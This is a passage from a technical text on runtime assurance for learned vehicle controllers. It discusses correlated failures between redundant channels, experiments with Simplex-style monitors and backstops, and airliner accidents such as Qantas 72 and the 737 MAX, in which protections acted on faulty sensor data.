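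Zhao and colleagues relax the requirement from perfect to *quasi-perfect*, meaning that the channel fails so rarely that it will probably never fail in service. They give the example of a reactor that needs its protection system twice a year for 50 years. A failure probability of 1 in 10,000 on each occasion gives a 99 per cent chance of no failures in that time. For a fleet of a million cars that each need their monitor once a year for 15 years, the same 99 per cent chance requires a failure probability of about 1 in 1.5 billion on each occasion.

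Designers can restrict the network to detecting obstacles and use a simple, verified rule to decide when to brake. This makes the rule easier to trust, but it still can't respond to an obstacle the network misses. If the primary controller relies on the same network, the miss belongs in M1.

### When the primary controller can try again

The discussion so far assumes that the primary controller proposes one command at a time, but many learned planners generate several paths and use the first one the monitor accepts. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft preprint by Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), shows how this weakens a monitor that makes occasional errors.

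Suppose the monitor wrongly admits 5 per cent of unsafe proposals, and the planner submits ten proposals that are all unsafe. If the monitor's errors are independent, the probability that it admits at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. With 50 proposals, it is 0.92. If the monitor makes the same mistake on all ten proposals or on none, the probability stays at 0.05. The worst possible pattern of errors across ten proposals gives 0.50. Independent errors are an advantage between two channels, but they do harm here because each retry is another chance for the monitor to admit an unsafe proposal, even if the planner is not designed to defeat the monitor.

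Wan and colleagues recommend that the monitor compute a set of acceptable commands, and that engineers bound the probability that this set contains any unsafe command. The safety argument then holds no matter how the primary controller chooses from the set. Wan and colleagues prove that no weaker condition can limit the admission of unsafe commands for every possible primary controller. They count a command as unsafe if it lacks a safety guarantee, so admitting one need not cause an accident. A control barrier function already defines such a set, as long as its model and its estimate of the vehicle's state are correct.

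The risk also accumulates over time. At ten decisions a second, a one-in-a-billion chance of error in each decision adds up to as much as 1 in 28,000 per hour. Wan and colleagues therefore want the check to be a fixed calculation that adds no random error. They would bound the remaining uncertainty, which is in the estimate of the vehicle's state, for the whole trip at once. Engineers also have to bound all the measured quantities together, because 95 per cent confidence in each of 13 independent measurements gives only 51 per cent confidence that all 13 are right.

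### What poor sensing makes impossible

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every monitor, however well designed. Consider a car in fog that proposes to keep its speed. In one situation the road is clear and the command is safe. In the other, a pedestrian is standing in the road and it is not. Let α be the probability that the monitor admits an unsafe command when the pedestrian is there, and β the probability that it rejects this command when the road is clear. (This β has nothing to do with the common-cause share.) Let δ measure how well the sensor data distinguish the two situations, from 0 if the data are equally likely in both to 1 if they never overlap. Then

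α + β + δ ≥ 1

The proof compares the probability that the monitor admits the command in the two cases. This probability is at least 1 − β on the clear road and at most α when the pedestrian is there. The monitor's decision depends only on the sensor data, so the two probabilities can differ by at most δ.

If the fog reduces δ to 0.1, a monitor that rejects the command on 20 per cent of clear roads will accept an unsafe command at least 70 per cent of the time when a pedestrian is there. Neither a better algorithm nor a better primary controller can lower that 70 per cent minimum.

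The car can still drive safely if it doesn't depend on telling the two situations apart. It can slow down enough to stop within the distance it can see, which is safe whether or not anyone is there. The designers can also restrict it to roads that pedestrians cannot enter, or have it hand over to the backup controller. Each of these options makes the car slower or less useful. The other option is to increase δ. Adding a second computer that analyses the same camera images does not change δ, but adding a radar that works in fog can increase it.

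## Laboratory and simulation experiments

The probability models require an estimate of how often two channels fail together. The best-known measurement was made in the 1980s on programs written by students, not on learned controllers.

The students were trying out *N-version programming*, which applies von Neumann's vote to software. Several people write the same program separately, and the computer accepts the majority's answer. Its supporters expected separately written programs to fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that expectation in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

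### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program takes up to 100 radar points, checks fifteen geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work, and answered their questions only by email so that nobody picked up an informal hint. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

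The 27 resulting programs all ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 true-or-false outputs differed from the corresponding output of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 per cent of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson measured, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

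Some pairs of programs did far worse than this average. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, although the Irvine program failed on fewer than one input in 1,000 overall. As a backup, it would have prevented none of the Virginia program's failures. Five other faulty Irvine programs shared no failures with that Virginia program. Without these counts, someone choosing a backup for it could have picked one that shared all of its failures or one that shared none.

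About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson thought such mistakes came from a poor grasp of geometry. They thought none came from the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier experiment revealed ambiguities.

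The same programs also provide good evidence for redundancy. Knight and Leveson reported in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while the average set of three, voting, failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, a voting set of three would have failed on about one. Voting therefore reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 17, but the rate was still about 40 times what the multiplication rule predicts.

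### The critics and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a pioneer of N-version programming, and his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise. With proper development methods and more testing, they said, programmers would have removed most of the shared faults before the programs went into use.

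Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were better than the critics'. In one UCLA experiment, the average program failed on 27 per cent of its inputs, compared with 0.07 per cent in Knight and Leveson's experiment. They admitted that this comparison may be unfair, since the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. They also pointed out that the UCLA programmers were students too. The most experienced programmer in their own experiment, they added, had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and his or her program had several faults that also appeared in other programs.

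The critics also cited a later UCLA experiment with six programs, in which programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. Counting identical faults doesn't show whether failures are independent, because different faults can cause failures on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson had found such faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of two programs. The UCLA experimenters had not published the figures needed to test independence. Their specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, so the six programs had less room to differ.

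Critics also objected that Knight and Leveson counted a set of three programs as failing whenever two of them failed, even if the two gave different wrong answers and a voter could at least detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has failed if it produces no answer when one is needed. That is right for an interceptor but less convincing for the paired computers on an A320, where one computer only has to detect a disagreement and disconnect. However, Knight and Leveson also repeated the vote separately for each output, as the critics had suggested, and got identical results. Each output was either true or false, so two programs that got the same output wrong must have given the same answer.

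The strongest support for Knight and Leveson comes from *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. According to the reply, its development method was close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics took part. The programs' failures were again not independent. Voting among groups of three programs again greatly reduced the average failure rate, this time from 6 in 1,000 to 2 in 10,000.

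It is unclear how far these results apply to other software. The Knight-Leveson programs had about 1,000 lines at most, and Knight and Leveson said their finding might not extend to other problems. The finding also applies more directly to duplicated channels than to a Simplex-style backup, whose monitor does a simpler job than the primary controller, so its programmers have fewer chances to make the same mistakes as the primary controller's programmers.

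Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that more experiments can't justify multiplying the failure probabilities of separate programs in the most critical systems. Knight and Leveson could reject independence with a million tests because the dependence between their programs was strong, but no practical number of tests could confirm independence for programs that hardly ever fail.

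### The same task given to coding agents

Language models can now write such programs cheaply, and Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, used them to repeat the experiment. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and went on to the million inputs. (These are ordinary programs written by learned models. They are not learned controllers.)

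Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Using different tools and programming languages did not prevent this, since the same few mistakes appeared across tools and languages. Ron and colleagues trace most of these mistakes to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which contradicts Knight and Leveson's earlier view that it had no such problems. If Ron and colleagues are right, clarifying the specification might remove more shared failures than adding another separately written program.

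Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for a single program to 131. Of the 17,296 possible sets of three, 11,844 never failed. The remaining 5,452 sets, nearly a third of the total, must therefore account for all the failures. They averaged about 416 failures per million inputs, slightly more than the average single program.

Programs can look very different and still fail on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) therefore measures differences in code separately from differences in failures, across twelve language models and 224 programming problems. Two neural networks with different architectures may also fail on the same inputs.

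### Objects that both camera and lidar miss

For vehicles, it matters more whether separately trained perception networks miss the same objects. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only network and a lidar-only network on the same recorded scenes. They checked which networks found each of 187,544 labelled objects, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic cones.

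The camera network missed 53.6 per cent of the objects and the lidar network missed 39.8 per cent. Cao and colleagues wanted to improve the combination of the two sensors and did not test whether the misses were independent, but their counts can be used to check. The share of objects that both networks missed was 31.2 per cent, compared with the 21.3 per cent expected if the misses were independent.

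| Distance from the car | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both would miss if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

Distance is one common cause, since far-off objects are hard for both sensors. But even within each distance band, the two networks miss the same objects more often than they would if their errors were independent, so something else, perhaps the object's size or another vehicle in the way, must also make some objects hard for both.

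A second sensor still helps. The lidar network found 42 per cent of the objects that the camera network missed, although it would have found 60 per cent if the two networks' misses had been independent. The camera adds most for small objects. 16.8 per cent of traffic cones were found only by the camera, compared with 2.9 per cent of trucks.

The ratio measured for these frequent failures can't be carried over to rare ones. Joint failures were 1.5 times as frequent as independence predicts, well below the factor of ten that Mobileye's argument can tolerate. But both networks fail so often that the ratio would have been only 1.9 even if the camera network had missed every object that the lidar network missed. For two subsystems that each fail once in 100,000 hours, the ratio could be many thousands.

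The miss rates also look worse than they would be in a moving car. An object counts as missed unless the network's estimate overlaps the object's true outline, seen from above, by more than a set amount. A pedestrian can therefore count as missed when a camera detects them but misjudges the distance. Cao and colleagues also score single moments, while a car gets many chances to detect an object as it approaches. Because they start from real objects, their counts leave out false detections.

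Cao and colleagues acknowledge that other networks would give different numbers. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) similarly warns that its conclusions are limited to the models and data tested. It leaves deriving general bounds, even for simple models, to future work.

### A learned planner with and without its backstop

Experiments on whole backstops measure how much safer the vehicle gets. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) is an early study but still provides one of the clearest comparisons. Its planner is a neural network trained on 300 hours of human driving to plan a car's path. The backstop checks each path against the car's physical limits, traffic rules and the predicted movements of other road users. If a path fails, the backstop chooses the most similar safe path from a set that includes keeping speed, keeping distance and stopping.

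The same planner drove through the same recorded scenes with and without the backstop, in a simulator that let the car depart from what the human driver had done.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | Planner with backstop |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Overly passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

Collisions fell by 95 per cent, and overly passive driving rose by 29.5 per cent. A car counted as passive if it was at least 5 metres per second slower than the human driver had been and had fallen behind the human's position. Vitelli and colleagues consider the increase in passive driving necessary to reduce collisions.

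They did not count false interventions separately, and passive driving is a poor measure of them. Some of the extra passivity may have been the right response to a bad plan, and a brief unnecessary correction would not have counted as passive. Uncomfortable braking did fall sharply, so the backstop at least did not achieve its safety through constant hard stops.

The planner was also very bad by the standards of a production car, with a collision about every 11 miles. Many of its mistakes were simple ones that a rule can catch, such as cutting corners or treating a bus as if it were the size of a car. A better planner would leave fewer of these for the backstop to catch. When Vitelli and colleagues tried planners trained on less data, the backstop kept collisions close to zero however poor the planner was. They take this as a sign that even an immature planner can be used safely. It could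 also mean that the remaining collisions depend mostly on the backstop's own weaknesses, in which case adding the backstop to a planner that rarely crashed would reduce collisions by much less than 95 per cent.

The simulation can't include perception failures, because the planner and the backstop both used the output of the same perception system, and the recorded scenes were made from that output. If the system had missed a pedestrian during recording, that pedestrian would be absent from the simulation and the car could not hit them. The 95 per cent therefore applies only to planning errors. In Littlewood and Rushby's notation, the experiment sets M1, the rate of missed interventions from shared parts, to zero.

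Vitelli and colleagues' backstop, though, relied on a separate program to predict the movements of other road users, and its predictions could be wrong. Prediction errors contributed to some of the planner's failures that the backstop did not fully correct. In one, the car was already close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the backstop's path did not leave a comfortable distance between the two vehicles.

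### Tests of the Simplex designs

Phan and colleagues tested Neural Simplex on a small simulated rover that drives to a target among twelve round obstacles. The backup controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs from random starting points, and the learned controller kept training whenever the backup was driving. Before this retraining, the learned controller triggered the monitor in 100 of 1,000 test runs and reached the target in 865. After about 71,000 updates, it triggered the monitor in 8 and reached the target in 970. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so part of the gain may come from learning that course.

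These figures measure how often the learned controller proposed a command that the monitor would have rejected, not how many crashes the monitor prevented. Phan and colleagues ended each test run at the first such command. Some of those runs might have reached the target without a collision, so the experiment has no count of false interventions.

The monitor had almost no chance to miss a necessary intervention. It predicts the rover's next position with the same equations the simulator uses to move the rover, and it has accurate readings from all 32 distance sensors. The rover is also slow enough to stop in 20 centimetres from its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, and its sensors have a range of 2 metres.

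Their pendulum tests of the two ways to train with a shield gave an even clearer result. Controllers trained on the backup's substitute actions proposed an unsafe command in all 1,000 runs, while those penalized for their own unsafe actions did so in none. Both learning algorithms they tried produced this result.

For Black-Box Simplex, Mehmood and colleagues simulated groups of F-16 fighters that start on a circle and fly towards its centre. The backup controller was a set of neural networks developed to prevent collisions between two aircraft. They tested this backup alone and with a monitor that checks its plans. In the three-aircraft test, two aircraft passed within 175 feet of each other when the backup acted alone, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With the monitor, which enforced a separation of 1,500 feet, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet.

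In the run with four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone made the aircraft swerve so widely that they never came within 5,342 feet of each other. Under Black-Box Simplex, the smallest distance was 1,600 feet, and the flight paths stayed much closer to the primary controller's straight lines. A monitor that checks the backup's plan can keep the primary controller in control for longer, because it doesn't have to intervene at every sign of danger. Mehmood and colleagues show this in a few chosen scenarios and don't report a rate of unnecessary interventions.

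As with the rover, the monitor and the simulator used the same model of the aircraft. In the largest test, fifteen aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart, half a foot more than the limit. At 807 feet per second, an F-16 covers half a foot in less than a thousandth of a second, so a slight gust or delay would have broken the limit, though the aircraft would still have been far from a collision. In a separate test with simulated robots, Mehmood and colleagues did allow for errors in the measured positions and speeds, and the extra calculation took only about 2 milliseconds.

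Computing time could be a greater problem for the aircraft. The laptop in the experiment simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time. If it had to simulate fifteen in turn, it could cover only about the next seven seconds of flight for each in the two seconds between commands. The stored plan would keep the aircraft safe if the check ran out of time, but the backstop would then overrule the primary controller for lack of computing power rather than because of any danger.

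Of these studies, only Tsai and Hariri's counts false interventions directly. They inserted faults into a simulated car's route planner, such as a command to skip a required stop, and ran 108 trials with each of several monitors. The car completed its mission in 44 per cent of trials without a monitor, and in the same share with a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety. With their own monitor, which also checks the mission, it succeeded in 73 per cent. In a small test of 36 trials per version with a learned controller, the success rate rose from 28 to 75 per cent.

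The inserted faults were exactly the kinds that the new monitor was designed to detect, so it predictably did better than a monitor designed for collisions. In trials without faults, it rejected between 1 and 11 per cent of acceptable commands, depending on how many steps ahead it predicted. This range is probably unreliable, because the rate rose with longer prediction up to six steps and then fell from 11 to 2 per cent at eight. The reported success rates in these trials are also all multiples of one-sixth, so there may have been as few as six trials per setting.

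The monitored car failed in 30 trials, and the backup controller had already taken over in all of them. In 24 of them, the failure involved driving safety as well as the mission. The backup could only keep its lane and slow down, which was often not enough in dense traffic. In most of these trials, the car needed a better backup controller, and improving the monitor's detection would have helped little because the monitor had already intervened.

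### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are usually tested without a vehicle. Researchers give the monitor a mixture of images like those in the training data and images from other sources, and set its threshold so that it accepts 95 per cent of the familiar ones. They then measure its missed alarms, the share of unfamiliar images that it also accepts. In an influential early benchmark, *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2018), Liang, Li and Srikant reduced this share from 34.7 to 4.3 per cent for one network that sorts small photographs into ten classes.

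That was a large improvement, but the test allows a false alarm on 5 per cent of familiar images, or one every two seconds at ten images a second. Engineers could reduce false alarms by making the monitor wait for several alarms in a row, but this helps less than the multiplication rule suggests, because consecutive images are nearly identical and a monitor that is wrong about one will probably be wrong about the next.

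A more basic difficulty is that a perception network can make mistakes on familiar inputs and handle unfamiliar ones correctly. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 images are unfamiliar, and the network makes mistakes on 5 of those and on 45 of the 980 familiar ones. A monitor that recognises unfamiliar images perfectly would get a perfect score on a benchmark for unfamiliar inputs. It would still catch only 5 of the 50 mistakes, and 15 of its 20 alarms would be unnecessary.

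In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2023) tested how well monitors recognised unfamiliar inputs and how well they caught a neural network's mistakes. Very good results on unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety, and the monitor that recognised those inputs best was not necessarily the best at catching mistakes. The researchers recommend judging monitors by how many wrong outputs they reject.

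The counts from Cao and colleagues support the same conclusion. Both networks missed 31 per cent of the objects, which were ordinary cars, cyclists and pedestrians in a standard collection of driving scenes. A distant pedestrian is a familiar sight, so a monitor could correctly classify the image as familiar while the network missed the person in it.

### Tests on the road and in the air

In simulation, a monitor can have the advantage of a model that matches the simulator exactly. Tests on real vehicles remove that advantage, but they also make it harder to compare performance with and without the monitor, because researchers cannot responsibly switch it off and count the crashes.

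After the simulations, Vitelli and colleagues drove SafetyNet for more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco, with a human safety driver on board. The backstop was in control for about 7.9 per cent of the driving time, but they do not say how much of this intervention was necessary. The drive was too short to compare with the simulation, because at 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles a car has an even chance of covering 150 miles without one. The safety driver could also have prevented a collision.

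The best-known flight tests of learned controllers used the X-62A, an F-16 modified to fly under experimental software. DARPA, the American military's research agency, announced in April 2024 that learned controllers had flown the aircraft in mock dogfights against a piloted F-16 in September 2023. Pilots on board could switch the learned controller off, and DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights.

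This is a good result for the learned controllers, but it shows little about how well their human backups would intervene, because they had nothing to correct. To measure missed interventions, a test team has to create the danger on purpose. The team can test a ground-collision avoidance system at a safe height by setting the ground level in the system's map thousands of feet too high and letting the primary controller descend towards that false ground.

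## Accidents in which a backstop acted on wrong data

Investigators found that automatic functions on four types of airliner in ordinary service had intervened because their data were wrong or because they processed correct data incorrectly.

In three of the four cases, the wrong data were measurements of the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the air meets the wing. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Airliners measure it with small vanes on the fuselage that turn with the airflow. On modern Airbus aircraft, the flight control computers push the nose down when the measured angle exceeds a limit. This protection is a backstop to the primary controller, which is the pilot or autopilot. If it intervenes falsely, it pitches down an aircraft that was not close to stalling.

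### Two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 when one of its three air data units began sending brief, wildly wrong values. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the unit was probably attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another. It marked the false angle-of-attack values as valid. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots received stall and overspeed warnings, although the aircraft was not close to either condition. The captain stopped trusting his own display and flew by the standby instruments and the first officer's display.

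For most measurements, the A330's computers used the middle of the three values, so one wild value had no effect. They treated angle of attack differently because sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When an aircraft slips sideways, the two on the right can both be wrong by a similar amount, which makes the middle value wrong too. The computers therefore averaged sensors 1 and 2, with a filter to keep out bad readings.

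If either sensor suddenly differed too much from the middle value, the computers ignored both and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next readings without comparing them or limiting how fast the value could change. A separate check rejected any unit that stayed wrong for more than a second. These steps protected against a single short spike or a sensor that failed and stayed wrong. But if a second spike was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it. On Flight 72, sensor 1 indicated 50.6 degrees at that moment and sensor 2 the correct 2.3, so the computers used an average of about 26 degrees.

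They responded by moving the elevators 10 degrees nose-down. Four degrees came from the stall protection and six from a function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but for about 1.8 seconds his input had no effect. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. The pitch-down injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, 12 of them seriously. A second, weaker pitch-down came less than three minutes later. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed about 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

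The A330's flight control computers, like the A320's, had command and monitoring channels. On Flight 72 the two channels disagreed, but only because they had read the spiking data at slightly different moments. This disagreement made the first computer give up control of the elevators. The second computer took over, applied the same algorithm to the same data, and commanded the second pitch-down. Littlewood and Rushby point out that this software had no dissimilar backup, and that sensor data processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system.

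Airbus introduced the flaw while correcting an earlier problem. The A330 and A340 had first used the same algorithm as the A320. On an A340 test flight in December 1991, the two right-hand sensors were temporarily wrong at the same time, and the computers rejected the left-hand sensor, which was correct. Airbus redesigned the algorithm and added the 1.2-second hold. Its engineers then looked for ways a false angle of attack could cause a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract. They found one, which required two air data units to be wrong at once, and calculated that it would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. They concluded that no failure of a single unit could cause such a pitch-down. They knew that isolated spikes occurred on many flights, but the supplier's list of possible failures did not include repeated spikes.

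The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. Regulators classed the event as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic", and the rules allow a hazardous failure up to once in 10 million hours, so the design complied. But Airbus had set a stricter target of one in a billion hours. At that rate, the chance of at least one such event in 28 million hours would have been about 3 per cent. It is more likely that Airbus's calculation left out the failure that caused the event than that Airbus was unlucky.

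Airbus gave crews a procedure for the fault and then rewrote the algorithm. The maker of the air data unit improved its self-test. Nobody established what triggered the spikes. One possibility was that a high-energy particle from the atmosphere struck a chip, but the ATSB had too little evidence to decide.

The same suspicion arose about a flight control computer after the JetBlue pitch-down of October 2025. Investigators linked that event to data corruption from intense solar radiation, according to AVweb's *EASA Issues Emergency Directive On A320 Aircraft*, though EASA's directive called the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". The autopilot stayed engaged and the aircraft lost little height, but Airbus asked for immediate changes to about 6,000 aircraft. EASA would ground any that had not received them by 30 November, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls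 around 6,000 A320s* (2025).

### Two frozen sensors that agreed

On Lufthansa Flight 1829, two sensors gave wrong readings at once, a failure Airbus had identified but considered too improbable to matter. The Airbus A321 left Bilbao in rain on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. According to an interim report by Germany's accident investigator, the BFU (2015), two of the three angle-of-attack vanes froze about eight minutes after take-off, at an outside temperature of −35°C. Both stayed at roughly 4.5 degrees for an hour and a half, while the third vane kept working.

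An angle of 4.5 degrees was normal for the climb, so nothing happened at first. But the limit for the stall protection falls as the aircraft flies faster relative to the speed of sound, because a wing stalls at a smaller angle at higher speeds. As the A321 climbed and accelerated, the limit fell to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen reading. The co-pilot noticed something odd on the speed scale and reasonably disconnected the autopilot, which would have disconnected itself only at one degree above the limit. With the autopilot off, the protection became active immediately and pushed the nose down.

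The co-pilot pulled the sidestick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the nose continued to drop and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. After about 45 seconds the commander took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off near 27,000 feet, having lost about 4,000 feet. He then had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level.

The third sensor was correct, but the computers used only units 1 and 2 to calculate the angle of attack as long as they accepted both. They also compared all three units, and about a minute after the dive began they rejected the third because it differed too much from the others.

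The crew confirmed their airspeed against tables of pitch and engine power, but their handbook had no procedure for what was happening. They exchanged text messages with technicians on the ground. An onboard maintenance message identified the third sensor, and the technicians suggested switching off its air data unit if necessary. The crew did this, but it made no difference. Sixteen minutes later the technicians, who had looked at the values from all three sensors, suggested that the first two might be frozen. When the crew switched off the second air data unit, the flight control system dropped to a simpler mode without the stall protection, which had been pushing the nose down for 55 minutes. The aircraft then flew normally again.

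If the aircraft speeds up in the dive, the limit falls further and the protection keeps pushing the nose down, and in the worst case even full back stick cannot stop it, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2017). Under an emergency procedure that regulators made mandatory in December 2014, pilots in such a dive had to switch off two of the three air data units. This deliberately removed the aircraft's redundancy, because the computers would turn off the protection only when too few units were left.

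Two vanes had frozen before, on an A320 that crashed near Perpignan, France, in November 2008, killing all seven people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water entered two of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors when workers rinsed it three days earlier, then froze at altitude. The crew, unaware of this, later slowed the aircraft at low height to check the stall protection, which failed to act, and the aircraft stalled. The same fault can therefore make the protection fail to intervene when it should or intervene when it shouldn't, depending on whether the vanes freeze at an angle below or above the limit that applies later.

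EASA (2012) gave A320 crews an emergency procedure for blocked sensors. It was concerned about a type of cone-shaped mounting plate that an earlier directive had required airlines to fit, and it withdrew that requirement. Regulators then had airlines replace the cone-shaped plates with flat ones. After the Lufthansa flight, they also ordered airlines to remove sensor models that seemed more vulnerable to bad weather. These measures make the sensors less likely to freeze, but they do not change the voting logic.

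Changing the logic took longer. The US Department of Transportation published a requirement for new flight control software that could better detect blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. Further blockages led to another version, which the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019) required on 1,250 American aircraft. The pilots' union wanted the installation deadline for A320 operators cut to 24 months, but the FAA kept it at 36, citing the overall risk and the supply of parts.

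A stuck vane is detectable in principle without a vote among sensors, because its reading stays constant while the aircraft turns, climbs and changes speed. But investigators may find little physical evidence of the cause afterwards. An inspection of all three Lufthansa sensors at the manufacturer, attended by the BFU, revealed no dirt, damage or defect that would explain the blockage.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

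The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward. At high angles of attack they push the nose up, so a pilot approaching a stall would feel the control column getting lighter, when certification rules require it to get heavier. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser to bring the nose down when the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off.

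MCAS was a handling function, not strictly a monitor. Boeing designed it to make the aircraft feel right to pilots, and it did not check whether their commands were about to take the aircraft out of the safe set. But when a measurement exceeded a limit, MCAS moved a control surface against the pilots' wishes, so a false reading could do the same harm as a false intervention by a backstop.

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, and MCAS used only one of them, alternating between flights. On Lion Air Flight 610, which left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read 21 degrees too high. In its final report of October 2019, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee traced the error to a repair shop in Florida that had miscalibrated the sensor during an overhaul. Mechanics had fitted it the day before the crash. No alert told the pilots that the two sensors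 disagreed, because Boeing's software mistakenly enabled that alert only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought.

Each time MCAS activated, it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. The pilots could reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control column, but MCAS could activate again five seconds after they released the switches. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped nose-down stabiliser movement, but Boeing had disabled that cutout for MCAS. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed less, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

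Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the previous evening. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they cut power to the stabiliser motor and continued to Jakarta. Pilots could therefore stop MCAS, but their manuals did not mention the system, and they had to recognise the problem while a stall warning shook the control column and other alerts suggested that the airspeed and altitude readings were unreliable.

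By the time Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, Boeing had told airlines to use the cutout switches. Shortly after take-off, the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one indicated about 15, and the one faulty reading was enough to trigger MCAS. The pilots used the switches to cut power to the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died. Ethiopian investigators blamed the bad reading on a defect in the aircraft's electrical system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) rejected this and thought that something, most likely a bird, had torn off the sensor's vane.

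Aviation rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, but MCAS won approval because the rule applies only to failures that the manufacturer has classified as catastrophic. Boeing had classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels lower, because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. In effect, Boeing used the pilots as the backstop for MCAS. The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser without simulating the bad sensor, so the test pilots had none of the other alarms that such a sensor sets off.

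Boeing also changed the design during development. The first version of MCAS acted only when the angle of attack and the force of a tight manoeuvre were both high, so a false angle-of-attack reading alone could not have triggered it in ordinary climbing flight. It could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. When Boeing extended MCAS to slower flight, it removed the force condition, which had depended on a different kind of sensor, and allowed four times as much movement.

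The MAX stayed grounded in the United States until November 2020. The FAA then required new software that compares the two sensors. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight. MCAS may activate only once each time the angle of attack rises, and it can no longer move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract with the control column. The FAA also required simulator training. EASA let the aircraft return as well but got Boeing to agree to develop a third source for the angle of attack, calculated from other measurements.

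### A real roll taken for a data fault

In the fourth case, the sensors gave correct data. American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, was flying from Boston to Miami on 12 May 1997 when it stalled at 16,000 feet near West Palm Beach. It rolled steeply left and right and lost more than 3,000 feet, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), and one passenger suffered serious injuries. As the pilots tried to recover, their main instrument displays went blank for a time.

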